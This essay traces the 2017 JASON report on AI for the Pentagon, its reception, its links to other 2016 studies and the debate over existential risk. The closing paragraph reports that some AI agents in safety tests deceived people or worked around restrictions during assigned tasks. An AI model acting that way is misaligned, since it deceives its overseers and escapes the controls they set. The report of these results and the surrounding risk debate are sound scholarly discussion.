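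The other recommendations were more practical. JASON wanted the Pentagon to support AI engineering, with particular attention to the "ilities", and to invest in the fastest-moving areas of AI, including deep learning. It also wanted knowledgeable program officers to follow those areas so that the department could be a "smart buyer" of commercial technology. It advised the Pentagon to label its own large data sets for research and save operational data wherever possible. It also recommended giving researchers inside and outside the department shared access to labeled data and powerful computers, because it had found that cutting-edge research was increasingly possible only for large organizations. Finally, JASON proposed a survey of small devices built into military equipment to see whether any justified special-purpose AI chips.

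### Release and response

The report reached the public quickly. On January 11, 2017, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists announced it in Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017) and linked to a copy on the federation's website. He focused mostly on the success of neural networks, the two meanings of "autonomy" and the difficulty of validating AI systems. He also went further than JASON by writing that a robot revolt might always remain fiction.

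The technology site Motherboard focused on AGI in its article *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, which also quoted two outside experts. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the research agenda behind the office's last question, agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term but called autonomous weapons a "crucial" issue and wanted a treaty on them. Andrew Owen Martin, the secretary of a British AI society, said that AGI was "not even possible", which JASON had not claimed. The article warned readers that JASON had seen only unclassified research.

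On January 23, Motherboard added a reply from a Pentagon spokesperson, who said that the department used JASON's insights to complement its own assessments. Officials read and considered all the group's recommendations when making "investment decisions" about research and future programs of record, the spokesperson said, but did not name any decision that followed from the AI study. Aftergood told the site that JASON's reports were "purely advisory" but often influential.

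According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), the Pentagon's unclassified investments in AI grew from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $927 million in fiscal year 2020. JASON had favored more investment in AI, but so had the advocates of the Third Offset, so the increase does not show whether the report changed any budget. The totals also do not separate AGI from other AI research, so they cannot show whether the Pentagon followed JASON's advice to keep its AGI portfolio modest.

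## How other studies of 2016 treated autonomy and general AI

JASON was one of several groups advising US officials on AI in 2016. Two Pentagon advisory boards, the White House, a panel based at Stanford University and a research organization with long ties to the Navy also worked on AI or autonomy in that period. None focused mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those that discussed it thought, much as JASON did, that it was far off or unnecessary for the work at hand. The groups disagreed more about what "autonomy" meant and how fast the Pentagon should move.

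### The studies and their links to JASON

In November 2014 the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition asked the Defense Science Board which scientific, engineering and policy problems hindered wider military use of autonomy. The board's response, the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), is dated June and came out in August, but the board had finished gathering information a year earlier. The study concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the Pentagon had to act immediately, both to use it and to counter adversaries who did. Because budgets were tight, the board proposed ten demonstration projects instead of major new programs. They included undersea vehicles that deal with mines on their own and software that quickly extracts intelligence from captured media.

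Pentagon leaders used the board's findings before they were published. In his December 2015 speech, Robert Work said that recent studies by the Pentagon and the board had shown "remarkable consistency" in pointing to human-machine collaboration and combat teaming, according to *Pentagon Seeks Smarter Machines*. Stephen Welby presented these priorities to JASON the following June, so the board's thinking probably reached JASON indirectly before the board's report was public.

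*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) had no military sponsor. It came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a planned century of reports from Stanford. The AI researcher Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary, endowed the study, according to GeekWire. Its organizers asked 17 experts, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, how AI was likely to affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel expected large changes in transport, health care and work, and saw no imminent threat to humanity. It left out military uses because it focused on cities.

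JASON still relied on the panel's report, quoting its assessment of the threat at length and citing it for the view that deep learning had displaced most older approaches to AI. JASON's extra condition for AGI, that a machine can sustain "long-term goals and intent", almost repeats the panel's phrase "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and JASON probably took it from there. The two reports therefore aren't independent opinions on general AI. JASON's footnote dates the panel's report June 2016, three months before publication, so JASON may have seen a draft or made a mistake.

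In October 2016 the White House released two documents from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. One of them, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, covered AI's implications for society and public policy. Officials held five public workshops and received 161 written responses while preparing it. They advised regulators to first ask whether existing rules already covered the risks of a product that uses AI, and they wanted the government to support research and monitor progress abroad.

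The companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set priorities for federally funded research, especially in areas that industry was unlikely to pay for. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research and development in 2015. Several of the plan's seven strategies, including those on human-AI collaboration, safety and security, and shared data sets, resemble JASON's recommendations.

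Two members of the task force that wrote the plan also briefed JASON. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation, who co-chaired the task force, briefed JASON on her agency's research relevant to general AI on June 28, 2016, thirteen days after the White House subcommittee ordered the plan. John Launchbury of DARPA had briefed JASON the day before. The overlap in the advice could have come from these contacts, though many AI researchers in 2016 would have given similar advice.

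The Defense Innovation Board, a separate panel of Pentagon advisers, proposed that the Defense Department set up a center for AI. The proposal concerned organization and did not depend on any view of general intelligence.

Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, examined what advances in AI and robotics would mean for autonomous weapons. He worked for CNA, a research organization with ties to the Navy. His study and JASON's are both dated January 2017, but CNA did not publish his until June 7, according to its staff page *Andrew Ilachinski*, so neither is likely to have influenced the other. A shorter version, CNA (2017), listed four gaps, concerning the Pentagon's acquisition process, the unpredictability of autonomous systems, the lack of an agreed concept of autonomy, and the separation between those who design such systems and those who plan how to use them.

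### Three uses of the word "autonomy"

The Defense Science Board held that autonomy begins when someone delegates a decision to a machine and sets limits on how it may act. Work and Welby also described autonomy as delegation. The board distinguished autonomy from automation, in which a machine strictly follows fixed rules. An autonomous machine can work out several courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, using information about the world, the situation and itself. The board acknowledged that no machine or person is strictly autonomous, so it often wrote of "autonomous capabilities".

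JASON warned that the word "autonomy" conflates two different ideas. One is freedom of will or action, which people have and an AGI would have. The other is the ability to follow a set of rules, perhaps a complicated one, in response to sensors, as in "automatic". According to JASON, the unmanned aircraft, ships and sentry robots of 2016 had only this second ability, and were "not even a small step" toward machines that set their own goals.

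JASON and the board defined autonomy differently. JASON's ordinary meaning of the word is close to what the board called automation, which the board did not count as autonomy. The board's autonomous machine chooses its own means to an end that somebody else has set, and it does not fit well under either of JASON's meanings. Yet Work wanted this kind of machine in his example of missiles that learn from one salvo to the next. JASON was right that loose talk of "autonomous weapons" could mislead the public. But its two meanings, following rules and having free will, leave out the practical question of how much of the choice of means a commander should hand over.

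Ilachinski and the board defined autonomy in almost the same way but disagreed about whether autonomous systems already existed. He wrote of the advantages such systems would bring "if and when" they arrived, because he expected them to handle situations that nobody had programmed or foreseen. The board thought many military and commercial systems already had some autonomy, and its main commercial example was Amazon's recommendation software and warehouse robots. Ilachinski considered the lack of a common language a major obstacle to developing autonomous weapons, and his disagreement with the board despite their similar definitions supports that view.

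### Whether to field systems now

The board wanted quick adoption of autonomy because it could let American forces decide faster than an opponent, and because the commercial technology behind it was available to everyone. JASON emphasized basic research and the immaturity of AI engineering.

Much of this difference comes from the assignments. The under secretary had asked about obstacles to operational use, and the board heard about a range of Pentagon programs, from research to equipment already in service. JASON's sponsor asked about the science of general intelligence, and JASON heard about no development programs. The board's call for trials of a mine-hunting vehicle therefore doesn't contradict JASON's view that deep learning was immature.

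The board and JASON also shared some worries. The board treated trust as the central problem. It wanted machines designed so that operators could tell during a mission whether they were working reliably and within their competence, and it called for new methods of testing. JASON found that most AI models need periodic retraining and that the Pentagon's purchasing process would have to allow for this. Both groups' advice fits poorly with approving a weapon once and then leaving it unchanged for years.

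A disagreement remains about the value of demonstrations. The board expected its projects to show military benefits quickly and build troops' confidence. JASON's account of neural networks is a reason for caution, because a demonstration covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try, and JASON expected dangerous failures outside those conditions. This caution matters more for software that picks targets than for software that plans deliveries of spare parts.

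Ilachinski's figures help explain why both groups had reasonable arguments. The board had good reason to complain about slowness, because the Pentagon took 91 months on average to go from first analyzing the options for a new system to having an initial working capability. In roughly the same time, AI researchers went from early experiments with deep learning on graphics processors to beating a world champion at Go.

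A Pentagon directive of November 2012 required testers to look for unanticipated behavior in autonomous weapons, under realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. Ilachinski argued that existing methods could not do this. An autonomous system has too many possible states to test them all, its behavior depends on changing surroundings, and a system that learns needs new tests as it gains experience. If he was right, faster purchasing alone would have given the Pentagon machines it could not test to its own standard. The board's timetable therefore depended partly on the verification research that JASON wanted the department to fund.

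### Forecasts of general AI

The Defense Science Board said the least about general intelligence, but it directly disagreed with JASON's sponsor, the research office, which claimed that versatile machines require AGI. The board wrote that there was "no need to solve the long-term AI problem of general intelligence" to build valuable applications. It did include some general abilities in a table of projected technology. The board thought that natural language processing and transparent decision logic were likely in the near term, and that scene understanding, judgment, the transfer of skills and the definition of goals might come in the long term.

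The Stanford panel's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence found no "general purpose" AI in existence. It described a field of specialized systems, each requiring years of focused research and its own careful construction. The panel did not expect machines with lasting goals of their own in the near future. It also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible", a much stronger claim than a forecast for 2030 requires.

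In the cover letter to the policy report, White House officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. In the report itself, the National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. However, a footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries in the future, which weakens the claim of consensus. The footnote also recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40.

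The officials concluded from this forecast that fears about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy", because the right measures for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. They said the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This argument is sensible if general AI is decades away, but it gives less guidance if progress is faster than expected, because the research would have less time to produce anything useful.

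The White House report drew some approval from people who disagreed about the danger of advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of such systems, called it "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended research. Oren Etzioni, a member of the Stanford panel who thought fears of advanced AI were exaggerated, said the report had somewhat eased his concern about media coverage.

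In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard objected to the officials' statement that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He guessed that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

### The dispute over existential risk

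JASON was blunter than the White House. After quoting warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, it wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats from AI seem "at best uninformed". It argued that such warnings come from predictions about AGI, a small part of the field, and have little to do with the areas where AI was advancing fastest. In support, it quoted the Stanford panel's finding that AI was not an imminent threat.

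This quotation supports less than JASON needed, because a threat can be real without being imminent. Stuart Russell, who had briefed JASON in July 2016, made that point in public a few months later, before JASON's report appeared. He was replying to an article in which Etzioni argued that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". He called this beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few of them were worried.

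In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had never asked the researchers he surveyed about danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was still worried. He and Dafoe compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because the worst harm is decades away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* was Etzioni's main target, had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

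They also warned against confidence that a technology will never arrive. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Simon, the subject of the White House footnote, was also an eminent expert and made the opposite mistake. These cases are a reason for wide margins of error in both directions.

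Dafoe and Russell's account of how the harm would arise is a more serious challenge to JASON. JASON associated the danger with machines that form their own goals and intent, whereas Dafoe and Russell placed it in a powerful system pursuing objectives that people had specified badly, with results those people might be unable to reverse. The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out its own dirt is a harmless example. A machine can cause this kind of trouble without a will of its own, so JASON's distinction between two kinds of autonomy does not answer the argument.

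Etzioni replied on November 2, 2016. He apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that scientists should judge claims about risk by data. He still disagreed on many of the details and said that "time will tell".

JASON cited no survey for its statement that most computer scientists found claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed." A 2016 survey suggests that specialists, at least, took the risks more seriously. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, 70 percent of the AI experts surveyed said that Russell's argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 11 percent said the problem was not real. But only 5 percent ranked it among the most important problems in the field, and a person can think a problem important without expecting it to threaten human survival.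 The survey also covered AI experts, while JASON wrote of computer scientists in general. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with JASON's statement.

### How the forecasts look in 2026

The Stanford panel's description of AI as a collection of specialized systems is out of date. A single model can now write software, prove new theorems and discuss a photograph, and companies use such models as agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. The White House forecast that general AI was "very unlikely" by 2036 now looks much too confident, although that date is still ahead and the forecast's definition requires human-level performance across the full range of cognitive tasks.

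JASON's weakest prediction was that the technologies behind the AI boom might affect AGI "only modestly". Today's general-purpose models came from deep learning, the subject JASON covered in most detail. White House officials made a similar mistake when they wrote of a broad chasm between narrow and general AI.

JASON was more careful when it said that systems built with deep learning might one day discuss whether the passer-by would tip the accordion player. Current models can discuss such a scene plausibly, though nobody can be sure what the passer-by will do. JASON had imagined training on a large collection of human actions, and developers instead used mostly text and images, but it was right that deep learning itself might be enough. The Defense Science Board had the order of events partly backward. Scene understanding and the transfer of skills, which it put in the long term, have advanced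 a lot, while transparent decision logic, which it expected sooner, is still a hard problem for large neural networks.

The evidence on existential risk remains incomplete. In safety tests, some AI agents have deceived people or worked around restrictions while carrying out assigned tasks. These results do not show that AI will threaten human survival, but they support Dafoe and Russell's narrower point, because the agents caused trouble without the independent goals that JASON thought a dangerous machine would need.
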